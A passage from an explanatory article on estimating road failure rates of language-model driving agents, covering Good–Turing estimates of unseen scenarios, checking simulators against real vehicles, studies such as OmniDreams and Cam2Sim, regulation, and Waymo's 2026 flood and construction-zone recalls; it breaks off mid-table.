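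Grouping generated scenes under a broader type can help a tester estimate how often such scenes occur on the road. A fleet's logs may show how often a vehicle encounters any large object in its lane, even if they contain no mattress. The generated mattresses, ladders and sofas can then serve as examples of this type, although the tester still has to guess what share of the encounters involves each object.

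For scenes that a fleet has never encountered, the tester can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a search of 10 million kilometres of driving finds none of the 100 strange scenes on a list. With 95% confidence, all 100 together occur at most 0.3 times per million kilometres, so even an agent that fails every time would have at most 0.3 extra failures per million kilometres. Adding up separate limits for each scene would give 30 per million kilometres, which is far too high, because the fleet would then have encountered about 300 such scenes. The joint limit is valid only if the list was written before the search and the search would have detected the scenes.

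That limit is still about as large as agent Y's whole failure rate in the invented example. A fleet with 100 million kilometres of logs and no sightings could reduce it to 0.03.

### Scenario types nobody has listed

The sum of exposure times failure probability leaves out every type that isn't on the list. Statisticians call the total probability of the unseen types the missing mass. The standard way to estimate it is the Good–Turing method, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

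$$\hat M=\frac{N_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of events observed and $N_1$ is the number of types that occurred exactly once.

Suppose a fleet records 2,000 unusual events in 10 million kilometres, and 60 types occur only once. If the tester removes one event at random, there is a 3% chance that no other event shares its type. The next event compares with the full record in nearly the same way, so it has about a 3% chance of being a new type. If another 25 types occurred twice, the 95% margin of error on this estimate is about 1 percentage point. The fleet meets 200 unusual events per million kilometres, so it will meet about six events of new types in the next million.

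The tester also needs the agent's failure rate in these events. The best available substitutes are the 60 types that occurred once. The tester can rebuild them in simulation and run an agent that has not trained on them. If the agent fails in 12 of the 60, unlisted types add about $6\times0.2=1.2$ failures per million kilometres, which is three times agent Y's total for types A and B.

The estimate rests on several assumptions:

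- Future events come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A fleet that moves from Phoenix to a snowy city will meet far more than 3% new types.
- The events are independent. One street festival could produce 20 sightings of the same odd vehicle, which would make $N$ too large.
- The fleet notices unusual events. Software that searches for cut-ins and debris won't record a truck that carries cones safely.
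- The tester decides what counts as a type before counting. Someone who treats cones, barriers and road signs on trucks as three types will find more single occurrences than someone who treats them as one.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because there is no natural way to divide traffic into types. The best division would group scenes in which the agent is about equally likely to fail, but the tester doesn't know how likely it is to fail in each scene. Reporting the estimate for both a coarse and a fine division would show how much it depends on this choice. The method also doesn't measure how severe the failures are, and an unlisted type could be much more dangerous than the listed ones.

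### Why there is no such rate for language-model agents

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an exposure-weighted failure rate on the road for a vision-language-action model. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of systems that plan a path directly from sensor data, recommends that researchers report confidence intervals for failure rates, among other results.

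Some studies come close to estimating a language-model agent's failure rate on the road. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) predicts in which scenes planners such as UniAD will collide, but does not combine the predictions with how often those scenes occur on the road. *TeraSim* (2025) gives a crash rate, but for Autoware's conventional planner with perfect information about its surroundings. In about 6,000 simulated runs, the planner crashed once every 240 miles, which *TeraSim* describes as about 2,000 times the human rate. That human rate is close to the rate of reported crashes in *Driving to Safety*, which also gives a higher estimate that includes unreported crashes. Compared with the higher estimate, the planner's rate is about 1,100 times as high. This is still a very poor result, and it could reflect faults in the planner, the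 simulated traffic or the connection between them.

Computing time would be manageable for a large laboratory if importance sampling worked as well for a VLA as it did for the vehicles that Feng and colleagues tested. With the accelerated version of Alpamayo 1.5, one step in AlpaSim took 463 milliseconds, so a 20-second run with ten steps per second takes about a minute and a half. At that speed, 190 million runs would take one computer about 560 years, but 91,000 would take about 98 days, or one day on 100 computers.

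The main obstacle is estimating how often each scene occurs on real roads. For a planner that receives exact positions, a scene consists of positions and speeds, which researchers can count in recordings. A VLA also reacts to colour, lighting, clothing and cargo, so a tester would need to know how often each combination of movement and appearance occurs to weight the VLA's failures correctly.

Failure probabilities may also differ between places. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's rank on a benchmark is a poor guide to its behaviour at a new site. The researchers edited 246 recorded scenes with pedestrians nearby and examined how the plans of end-to-end and VLA models changed. When the pedestrian was on the planned path, only 1.9% of the responses were genuine avoidance. The test was open-loop, so it doesn't give a collision rate. But a model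 that seems safe mainly because it plans to drive slowly might have a different failure rate in a city where traffic moves faster.

Simulation can also get more out of a limited amount of road driving. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs some real measurements with simulated ones, estimates how they are related, and uses many more simulations to reduce the variance of the real-world estimate. With unlimited simulations and a correlation of $\rho$ between the paired results, the variance is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the variance as much as driving 2.8 times as far. This works for frequent events such as hard braking, but the fleet would have almost no real deaths to estimate the relationship from.

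A developer could start with a failure rate for only those types of event that are easy to count, such as cut-ins and pedestrians stepping out, and only where the vehicles and people look ordinary. This would be a real improvement on a benchmark percentage, but it would leave out the cone truck and similar scenes, which were the reason for putting a language model in the car.

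## Checking the simulator against real vehicles

The failure probabilities in these estimates come from simulated runs, so any error in the simulator carries over into the estimated rate. To find such errors, a tester has to run the same agent through the same scenes in a real vehicle and compare the outcomes.

A disagreement is either false confidence, where the agent passes in simulation but fails in the real vehicle, or a false alarm, where it fails only in simulation. Here are invented results for 200 scenes, each run both ways:

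| | Real vehicle passes | Real vehicle fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent passes in simulation | 165 | 15 (false confidence) |
| Agent fails in simulation | 15 (false alarms) | 5 |

The simulator missed 15 of the 20 real failures, and 15 of the 20 failures it reported did not happen in the real vehicle. A tester who compared only the failure rates would not notice these errors, because the rate is 10% in both settings. The verdicts agree in 85% of the scenes, but a simulator in which nothing failed would agree in 90%. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish all four numbers.

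A developer can reduce false confidence by making the simulated test stricter, for example by requiring a gap of 2 metres to every pedestrian instead of 1. This will produce more false alarms, which take up engineering time but don't injure anyone.

Some disagreement between simulated and real runs is ordinary variation. If an agent fails a scene in half of its real runs, two real runs of that scene will have different outcomes half the time. The tester should repeat some of the real runs to measure how much outcomes vary without the simulator.

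### Six components of the reality gap

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six components, each of which can be real or simulated. The examples here are illustrative:

| Component | Example of a mismatch | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario: road, weather and light | The simulated road is dry, but the real one is wet | False confidence |
| Actors: other road users | A replayed car doesn't brake for the tested vehicle | False alarm |
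| Perception: sensors and their output | The renderer smears the edge of the lane | False alarm |
| Localisation: the vehicle's estimate of its own position | The simulator supplies the exact position, but the real estimate is half a metre off | False confidence |
| Actuation: steering, brakes and vehicle motion | The simulated tyres grip too well | False confidence |
| Computing platform: the computer and driving software | The clock stops while the model computes | False confidence |

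Most of these mismatches could also cause the opposite error. For instance, a renderer that draws pedestrians unusually sharply makes them too easy to detect.

A mismatch affects the test result only if it changes what the agent does by enough to alter the verdict. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. With a reaction time of 1.2 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the real car needs 30.4 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h. If the simulated car reacts a tenth of a second sooner, it stops after 29.1 metres and passes the test. If the pedestrian is 50 metres ahead, the same error doesn't change the verdict.

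When a conventional system's real and simulated runs disagree, the tester can look for the cause by comparing the lists of detected objects from each run. A vision-language-action model usually provides no such list. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that learned components can respond differently to real and synthetic images that look alike to a person.

A reasoning trace can partly fill this gap. If the agent writes "truck carrying cones" for the real image and "roadworks ahead" for the rendered one, the tester has found a difference in perception. But even when the traces match, the agent may choose different paths.

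### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed work published since 2018 and selected 235 studies from 4,195 search results. Of the selected studies, 76% tried to reduce the reality gap, and some of these also measured it. The other 56 only measured it.

About 94% of the studies reported some kind of validation or measurement, but this category is very broad. Only 132 studies directly compared matched simulated and real results, and some of those used recorded data. In 50 studies, the comparison used physical experiments and real content for the scene, sensing and vehicle control.

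The measurements are of four main types: sensor output, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used more than one type, nine used at least three, and three used all four. Thirty-four studies measured safety outcomes, such as collisions. If a study measures only how similar simulated images are to real ones, a tester can't use it to determine whether the remaining differences would change a test's verdict.

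A study that used several families may still not have traced how a difference in the images affected the agent's behaviour and then the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how many studies did this. We therefore have no typical rate of false confidence or false alarms to apply to a new simulator.

There is even less evidence on language-model agents. The review includes 29 studies of complete modular driving systems, but only eight of end-to-end systems and three of agents that use a language model or other foundation model for reasoning. Only two studies tried to reproduce the computer's timing in simulation. Timing could easily be the largest source of false confidence for an agent that takes half a second or more to decide.

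Claims about transferring skills to real driving can also rest on recordings alone. In *CoC-VLA*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained one vision-language model on simulated rare events and another on real driving data. They used a third network, a discriminator, to help make the two models' internal features more alike. They say this transfers the ability to handle uncommon scenarios from simulation to the real world. However, they tested it on nuScenes-VLM, a dataset of recorded driving, so the result doesn't show how a real vehicle would behave with the model in control.

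### A validation procedure

The tester should begin with the decision that the simulator has to support. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new software version stops for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles, in daylight and at speeds up to 50 km/h. A check of the simulator could then go like this:

1. On a closed track, let the agent drive a real vehicle towards a soft dummy that moves into its path. Record the images, the agent's outputs, the timing of each command, and the exact positions of the vehicle and the dummy.
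2. Rebuild each run in the simulator with the same software version and the measured computing delay.
3. Move the simulated vehicle along the real path, and compare the images and the agent's response to them. Since the path is fixed, any systematic difference in the response comes from the images.
4. Send the recorded steering and brake commands to the simulated vehicle and compare its motion with that of the real one. This tests actuation.
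5. Let the agent drive in the simulator. Compare where it starts to brake, how close it comes to the dummy, and whether it passes.
6. Write down the conditions in which the results agreed closely enough for the decision.

Steps 3 and 4 help explain any disagreement in step 5. If the tester adjusts the simulator to match some of the real runs, the final check needs different runs. Many of these should be close calls, because almost any simulator will match the real result when the dummy appears 100 metres ahead.

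The image comparison in step 3 needs more than one measure of realism. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports a test of a faster image decoder using the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated clips with those of real ones (lower is better). The distance rose from 24.8 to 45.4, a large loss of realism, but the accuracy score of a lane detector run on the images fell only from 0.828 to 0.813. An agent that mainly follows lanes might drive just as well with the faster decoder, while one that has to recognise a strange object in the distance might not.

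When a scene is too dangerous to stage completely, a tester can drive a real car on an empty track and insert a virtual pedestrian into its camera images. This is a form of vehicle-in-the-loop testing, and Lambertenghi and colleagues found 28 studies that used such on-road tests. The brakes, tyres and computer are real, so the test includes their delays and limits. The pedestrian's appearance is still synthetic, and that may be the hard part for a language-model agent.

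The conditions in step 6 are the simulator's domain of validity. For the pedestrian test, they might be daylight, a dry road, speeds up to 50 km/h, adult pedestrians, and paths within a metre of those driven on the track. The statement should also name the software versions of the agent and the simulator. Retraining can make an agent sensitive to a detail in the images that an earlier version ignored, so the developer should repeat at least some of the close calls after each major change.

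### Correlation, ranking and absolute error

When several agents have driven both simulated and real vehicles, the tester can compare their failure rates in three ways. Correlation measures how closely the simulated and real rates follow a straight line. Rank agreement measures whether the simulator puts the agents in the same order by failure rate as real driving does. Absolute error is the size of the difference between the simulated and real rates, in percentage points.

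One measure of rank agreement, used in robotics, is the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\;\mathbf 1[\text{simulator reverses the order of } i \text{ and } j]$$

Here $R_i$ is the real failure rate of agent $i$, and the last factor is 1 if the simulator gets the order of the pair wrong and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the largest ranking error for each agent and averages these errors over all $N$ agents. Swapping two agents with similar real failure rates therefore adds little.

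Here are invented failure rates for four agents in a lenient simulator and a noisy one:

| | Real | Lenient simulator | Noisy simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 5% | 19% |
| Agent B | 12% | 3% | 11% |
| Agent C | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Agent D | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Correlation with real rates | | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0 points | 2 points |
| Mean absolute error | | 8.25 points | 1.75 points |

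Failure rates in the lenient simulator correlate perfectly with the real ones and rank the agents correctly, but they are only a quarter as high. A developer who only needs to pick the best agent would correctly choose D. But a developer who releases any agent that fails in at most 3% of the scenes would release B, C and D, whose real failure rates are 12%, 8% and 4%. Using the noisy simulator, the same developer would correctly release none of the four agents, but would rank C ahead of D, even though C fails twice as often.

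Keeping the lenient simulator and multiplying its results by four works only if the factor is the same for the next agent. If the simulator is lenient because its clock stops while the model computes, a slow agent will need a larger correction than a fast one.

### OmniDreams and NuRec

NVIDIA's engineers used rank agreement to check OmniDreams, their generative world model. They compared it with NuRec, the neural reconstruction simulator that AlpaSim normally uses, on 501 20-second scenes. Three of the four driving policies were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two or one of its cameras, and the fourth was a world-action model trained from OmniDreams itself. As in the tests of Alpamayo-R1, AlpaSim counted collisions and road departures only if the vehicle was within 4 metres of the recorded path.

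The ranking for all incidents combined was the same in both simulators. The world-action model came first, followed by Alpamayo 1.5 with four cameras, two cameras and one. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* argues that NuRec's results strongly indicate how each policy would behave in reality, because NuRec is fitted to a real recording and the test stays near the recorded path. The paper concludes that OmniDreams is "a faithful proxy of the real world" for comparing policies.

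The first part of this argument is reasonable for the images, because NuRec's images should closely resemble what the camera recorded if the viewpoint is near the original path. But none of the four policies drove a real vehicle through these scenes, so there were no real outcomes to compare with the simulated ones.

The two simulators also used the same traffic and vehicle physics. NVIDIA's team changed only the source of the camera images, which is the right way to isolate their effect. But an error in the shared traffic or physics would affect both sets of results and could cause the rankings to agree.

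Rear-end collisions are a likely example. In a separate AlpaSim test on 574 scenes, the world-action model collided in 4.2% of runs and Alpamayo 1.5 in 6.9%. Rear-end collisions accounted for 2.3 of the 2.7 percentage points between them. If the cars behind were replaying recorded movements, some of these collisions would not have happened with real drivers. OmniDreams would then match NuRec's ranking partly because it reproduces an artefact of AlpaSim.

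Four policies are also very few for a test of ranking. If all 24 possible orders were equally likely, two simulators would agree by chance about 4% of the time. But three of the policies were the same model with fewer and fewer cameras, so their order was easy to guess in advance. If we assume that order, only the world-action model's position is uncertain, and the chance of agreement rises to one in four. The world-action model may also have an advantage in OmniDreams, because the images there come from the system it was trained from. This can't be the only reason for its rank, since it also came first in NuRec, but it could have increased its lead in OmniDreams.

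Each policy made a new plan every 533 milliseconds, to match the batches in which OmniDreams produces images. The result may not hold for agents that plan ten times a second, as Alpamayo 1.5 does in NVIDIA's usual tests.

The comparison is still useful evidence that replacing NuRec's images with generated ones didn't change a fairly predictable ranking in situations close to recorded driving. It is much weaker evidence about failure rates on real roads, because the ranking would be the same if OmniDreams produced half as many incidents as NuRec in every case.

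NVIDIA's engineers studied how the simulated images change when an agent leaves the recorded path. They saved the paths from closed-loop runs, replayed each one in both NuRec and OmniDreams, and grouped the videos by average distance from the recorded path. The two simulators had similar Fréchet video distances near the recorded path. Further away, NuRec's images quickly became less realistic, while those from OmniDreams changed much less.

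If an agent moves 3.5 metres to the left to pass a stopped van, for example, its cameras see past the van sooner than the recording vehicle's cameras did. A cautious agent might brake for the blur or floating shapes that NuRec renders behind the van. The reference is therefore least reliable during evasive manoeuvres.

OmniDreams produces a cleaner picture in this situation, but a low Fréchet video distance shows only that its videos resemble typical driving footage. If a child was behind the van, hidden from every sensor, the recorded scene layout won't contain the child, and OmniDreams may show a realistic but empty pavement.

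Its images also get worse as a clip goes on. In 20-second clips, the Fréchet video distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. A tester who stages a hazard 18 seconds into a run should check whether the agent responds the same way when the hazard appears after three seconds.

### Cam2Sim on a street in Munich

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated runs with runs in a real car. The car, a Volkswagen Passat, drove along a 450-metre residential street in Munich with parked cars and three bends. DAVE-2, a small neural network without a language model, steered from the front camera image, and a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h.

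They then rebuilt the street in CARLA and let DAVE-2 drive it with two kinds of images, some from CARLA's normal rendering and some from Gaussian splatting. Gaussian splatting, which NuRec also uses, represents a recorded scene as many small, soft-edged, coloured shapes.

| | Real car | Gaussian splatting | Normal CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of route completed | 100% | 100% | 20% to 23% |

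With CARLA's normal images, two of the simulated cars left the road and one crashed into another car, all at about the same point on the route, which suggests a systematic cause. The road layout was the same in both simulations, so the images caused the failures. These failures were a false alarm, since the system could drive the street, but a developer who had tested only with the normal images would have rejected it.

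With Gaussian splatting, the verdicts matched but the driving was less similar. The simulated car was outside the reference driving corridor at 67.3% of its recorded positions, by about half a metre on average. Its steering was about a quarter less jittery than the real car's. If the gap between the parked cars had been narrower, half a metre could have changed the verdict.

Jannussi and colleagues call these results preliminary. The real car succeeded in all three runs, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Because the real car never failed, the experiment also could not detect false confidence. The experiment is relevant to ordinary road cars because it used one on a public street, but the speed was low, the simulation had no moving traffic, and the model controlled only the steering. An agent pretrained on millions of varied images might be less affected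 by CARLA's rendering than DAVE-2 was.

### A stunt manoeuvre with a Mini

Cam2Sim mainly tests perception. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) provides evidence about actuation near the limits of tyre grip. It studies the J-turn, in which a car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards. The controller follows a fixed schedule of steering, throttle and brake commands. It builds on a method in which language models revise the schedule between simulated trials, but no language model makes decisions during the turn.

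They used CARLA to find conditions in which the turn should be safe, then recorded two J-turns by a real Mini Cooper S in a car park. Both succeeded. The table compares them with the average of the successful simulated runs:

| | Real turn 1 | Real turn 2 | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak turning rate | 40.0°/s | 127.8°/s | 150.0°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.55 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 17.03 m/s² |
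| Peak body roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

The simulator predicted the change of heading well. Chandra Shekar and colleagues also compared the real car's turning rate with the rate in 98 simulated runs under the conditions used to develop the controller. The rate peaked at 208 degrees per second in those runs and at 40 in the first real turn. The researchers attribute most of this gap to speed, since the simulated car reached 12.8 m/s and the real one only 5.6.

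If turning rate is proportional to speed, 208 degrees per second becomes 91 at the lower speed. One real turn was less than half that rate, and the other was 40% above it. The study lists speed-adjusted turning rate among the quantities that match, but two turns that differ this much can't really establish a match. The study also reports a close match in sideslip, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves, but the researchers calculated the real car's sideslip from its change of heading, so this adds little to the heading result.

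The car's speed can't explain these forces. The simulated sideways acceleration was 17 m/s², about twice what tyres can provide on dry asphalt. Harder sideways acceleration should make a car lean more, yet the simulated car leaned only about a tenth as much as the real one. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

Few road cars will ever perform a J-turn, but some will have to swerve hard. A car travelling at 50 km/h that can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² needs about 1.2 seconds and 17 metres of road to move 3 metres sideways. At 17 m/s² it would need only about 12 metres. If the simulated car can sustain the higher acceleration, an agent could dodge an obstacle in CARLA that it would hit on the road. But the higher figure may come from brief spikes in the simulated measurements that have little effect on the car's path. Sending the commands from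 a real emergency swerve to the simulated car, as in step 4 of the procedure, would show which is true. We can't judge from the J-turn results whether CARLA's physics is accurate enough for gentle driving.

The real turns also took place only in conditions where the simulator predicted success, which is sensible for safety but limits what the experiment could find. It could have revealed cases where the simulator wrongly predicted success, but not cases where it wrongly predicted failure, because nobody tried the conditions in which the simulated car failed.

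### Correcting simulated results with paired trials

Like *Sim2Val*, Badithela and colleagues (2025) combined a few real runs with many simulated ones, in their case for robot manipulation. In the simplest form of this approach, the corrected failure rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}X_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-X_i)$$

where $X$ is a simulated result and $Y$ a real one, each 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The first term is the failure rate in $N$ simulated runs. The second is the average difference between reality and simulation in $n$ scenes run both ways.

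Suppose an agent fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated runs. The tester then runs 100 scenes of the same kind both in simulation and in a real vehicle. The agent fails in both settings in four scenes, only in the real vehicle in five, and only in simulation in one. The real failure rate in these scenes is 9% and the simulated rate is 5%, so the correction is 4 percentage points. Adding it to the original 4% gives a corrected rate of 8%.

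The standard error is 2.4 points, compared with 2.9 for the 100 real runs alone, so adding 10,000 simulated runs improved the estimate about as much as 39 more real runs would have. That may be worthwhile if each real run takes an hour on a test track, but 10,000 more real runs would have improved the estimate far more.

The gain depends on whether simulated and real failures happen in the same scenes. The simulator in the first table has the right failure rate, but its failures are mostly in the wrong scenes, so this correction would make the estimate noisier than ignoring the simulator. *Sim2Val* reduces this problem by giving simulated results less weight when they are poorly correlated with real ones.

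The method also needs the paired scenes to be a random sample of the scenes in the larger simulation. If the tester pairs only the scenes that are easy to stage on a track, the correction may be wrong for the rest.

A more basic difficulty is that a small set of paired scenes can miss rare failures. If the agent passes all 100 paired scenes in both settings and fails in 0.1% of the 10,000 simulated runs, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.1%. But 100 pairs without a hidden failure are compatible with hidden failures in up to 3% of scenes, which is 30 times the estimate. Reducing that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs.

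Measuring the share of real failures that the simulator misses takes even more driving. If the simulator reproduces 29 out of 29 real failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses at most about 10% of real failures. An agent that fails in 5% of track runs would need about 580 runs to produce 29 failures. If a scenario occurs once per million kilometres on public roads and the agent fails in 10% of those cases, the fleet would have to drive about 290 million kilometres to record 29 failures.

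Ordinary fleet recordings can't replace these pairs. If a person was driving when a fleet vehicle met a cone truck, the recording contains real images but doesn't show what would have happened with the agent driving. The tester can still use the recording in step 3 of the procedure, which compares how the agent responds to real and simulated images along the same path.

The cone truck would be fairly cheap to stage. A tester could hire several trucks, load them with cones in different ways and have the agent follow them around a closed track in different light. Thirty or forty runs, each repeated in simulation, could show whether the simulator is roughly accurate for this kind of scene. But they couldn't be used to correct the simulator's results for a mattress on a car roof or a scene nobody has thought of staging.

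## Simulation in safety cases and the record on public roads

A developer who has checked a simulator against real vehicles can use its results in a safety case. Suppose the claim is that a driverless vehicle stays out of closed freeway lanes. The developer would have to show that the vehicle recognises a closure from a row of cones, that it keeps out even when the open lanes are full of slow traffic, and that it leaves safely if it does get in. No single kind of test covers all of this:

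| Source of evidence | What it can show about closed lanes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Responses to many combinations of cones, signs, light and traffic | Closures nobody thought of staging, and errors in the simulator |
| Closed track | Whether real sensors detect real cones, and whether the vehicle brakes in time | Most of the variety, and ordinary traffic |
| Supervised driving | Responses to closures as road crews actually build them | What would have happened if the human driver had not taken over |
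| Monitoring after release | How often the fleet enters closed lanes | Any warning before release |

Simulation can also estimate how often the software would have crashed if the human supervisor had not taken over. The developer recreates the moments before each takeover and lets the software keep driving. If human drivers take over 100 times in 50,000 kilometres and five of the recreated scenes end in a collision, the estimated rate is one collision per 10,000 kilometres. If the simulator misses half of the collisions that would have happened and raises no false alarms, the true rate is one per 5,000 kilometres.

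### What authorities ask of a simulator

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Its annex lists traffic scenarios, such as a stationary obstacle that comes into view when the car ahead changes lane. It also sets requirements for the credibility of the "virtual toolchain", meaning the simulator and the software around it. Manufacturers who rely on simulated results must document what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether the code and inputs are sound, what skills users need, and whether the tools suit the conditions in question. They must compare simulated runs with real ones to show accuracy, and the suitability requirement is close to the concept of a domain of validity. The annex also covers reporting once vehicles are in service.

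The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. Under the published amendment, manufacturers have to extend their safety management to any organisation involved in developing or running the system, including suppliers. This could matter to a carmaker that buys its language model from another company.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries outside Europe also use, has worked since 2021 on a "multi-pillar" method that combines simulation, track tests and road tests with audits and monitoring. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are in two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 for countries that approve vehicles before sale and Global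 Technical Regulation No. 26, a model that countries write into their own law.

Both rest on a safety case. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft that went to the forum requires manufacturers to show that their simulation, track tests and road tests are credible. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. This makes sense for rare events, since developers soon start training on any fixed list of tests. But officials then have to judge whether, say, 100 paired runs are enough, and they could reasonably disagree.

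The United States has no equivalent federal approval step. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects afterwards. A manufacturer that recalls a vehicle files a report with headings for the defect, risk, cause, chronology and remedy, but not for the simulated tests that preceded the release.

California does require permits for driverless fleets. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the roads and conditions in which a fleet may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission reviews the fleet's passenger safety plan. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 let it restrict one kind of driving without withdrawing the whole permit. The DMV restricted Waymo in this way in November.

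None of these rules appears to treat language-model components separately. The EU annex on virtual tools and reporting has no heading for them, and the summary of the UN technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes requirements for the driving system as a whole. A developer would therefore have to address a language model's problems, such as random outputs and slow decisions, under the general requirements. An authority that didn't know to ask whether the simulator's clock stopped while the model computed could accept a test that was much too easy.

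### Waymo's reference drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates the largest driverless fleet in the United States. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles. The company favours simulated traffic that reacts to its vehicle over replayed recordings.

A simulated collision rate means little on its own when the tester chose the scenes, so Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver. In its collision-avoidance testing, the software and the modelled driver face the same conflict, such as a car pulling out of a side street. The modelled driver is sober and always watching the hazard, so it sets a stricter standard than the average person would. In June 2026, Waymo presented a newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD), published with Delft University of Technology.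 Dent (2026) reports in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* that the company likened ReD to a behavioural crash dummy.

The result depends heavily on how good the reference driver is. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 26 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, and the software and the reference driver both brake at 7 m/s². Software that reacts in 1.0 second hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h. A reference driver who needs 1.2 seconds hits them at 28 km/h, so the software looks better than a human. A reference driver who needs 0.8 seconds stops a metre short, so the software looks worse. The reference driver's reaction time therefore needs to come from data on real drivers in similar conflicts, and the developer should fix it before seeing the software's results.

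A reference driver model is most useful when the right response is obvious and the hard part is braking or swerving in time. It is less useful on a flooded street, where reacting quickly does not help a driver who wrongly thinks the water is shallow. The model would need to represent how people judge the water, and few recordings could provide the data for that.

Waymo uses software called the Critic to find bad driving in simulation and on the road, and presents it as protection against a driving system "grading its own homework". But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so the Critic may not be fully independent of the software it checks. If the foundation model represents temporary road closures poorly, the simulator may draw them badly, the driving software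 may ignore them and the Critic may fail to flag the mistake. Waymo reduces this risk by having engineers examine difficult cases and by checking each planned path with a separate validation system in the vehicle. Only an outside comparison could measure how much risk remains.

Waymo doesn't regard simulation as sufficient, arguing that driving without a human driver reveals situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". Its 2026 recalls provide several examples of such situations.

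### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that Salado Creek swept the vehicle away and crews recovered it four days later. On 4 April, another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water in the same city.

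Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May. The filing describes the defect as slowing without stopping after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so we don't know why the software didn't stop the vehicles.

The vehicle had recognised the hazard but chosen the wrong action. It could have scored full marks on a test of identifying what was in photographs of floods. The incident is a real example of how a system can describe a scene correctly without acting sensibly in it.

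Waymo's February demonstration of its world model had included flooded streets, so the company could generate such scenes. But the demonstration doesn't show which tests Waymo ran or whether the software failed any of them. Waymo may have tested the software only on slow residential streets, for example, or the simulated water may have looked deeper than the water in San Antonio.

The interim remedy kept the vehicles away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. In the failure-rate formula, Waymo reduced the exposure $e_i$ and left the failure probability $p_i$ unchanged. This is legitimate in a safety case, because a developer can narrow the claim until the evidence supports it, but it depends on forecasting floods well. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

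### Cones that really did close the lane

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. Six vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs, and on 18 May seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

This is the opposite error to braking for the cone truck. A developer who fixes one error by making the software less sensitive to cones could make the other more common, so a test set needs both scenes.

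Waymo attributed the defect to two problems, one or both of which could occur in an event. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Testing one hazard at a time would miss the second problem, because a vehicle might respect a closed lane until a lorry drifts towards it from the other side.

Waymo's remedy was new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the vehicle when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. It began returning vehicles to freeways on 25 June, and all of its driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

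Closed-lane events continued after the update. In November, Waymo recalled its fleet of 4,488 vehicles over the same type of event, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports:

| Period | Vehicles entering closed freeway areas | Software |
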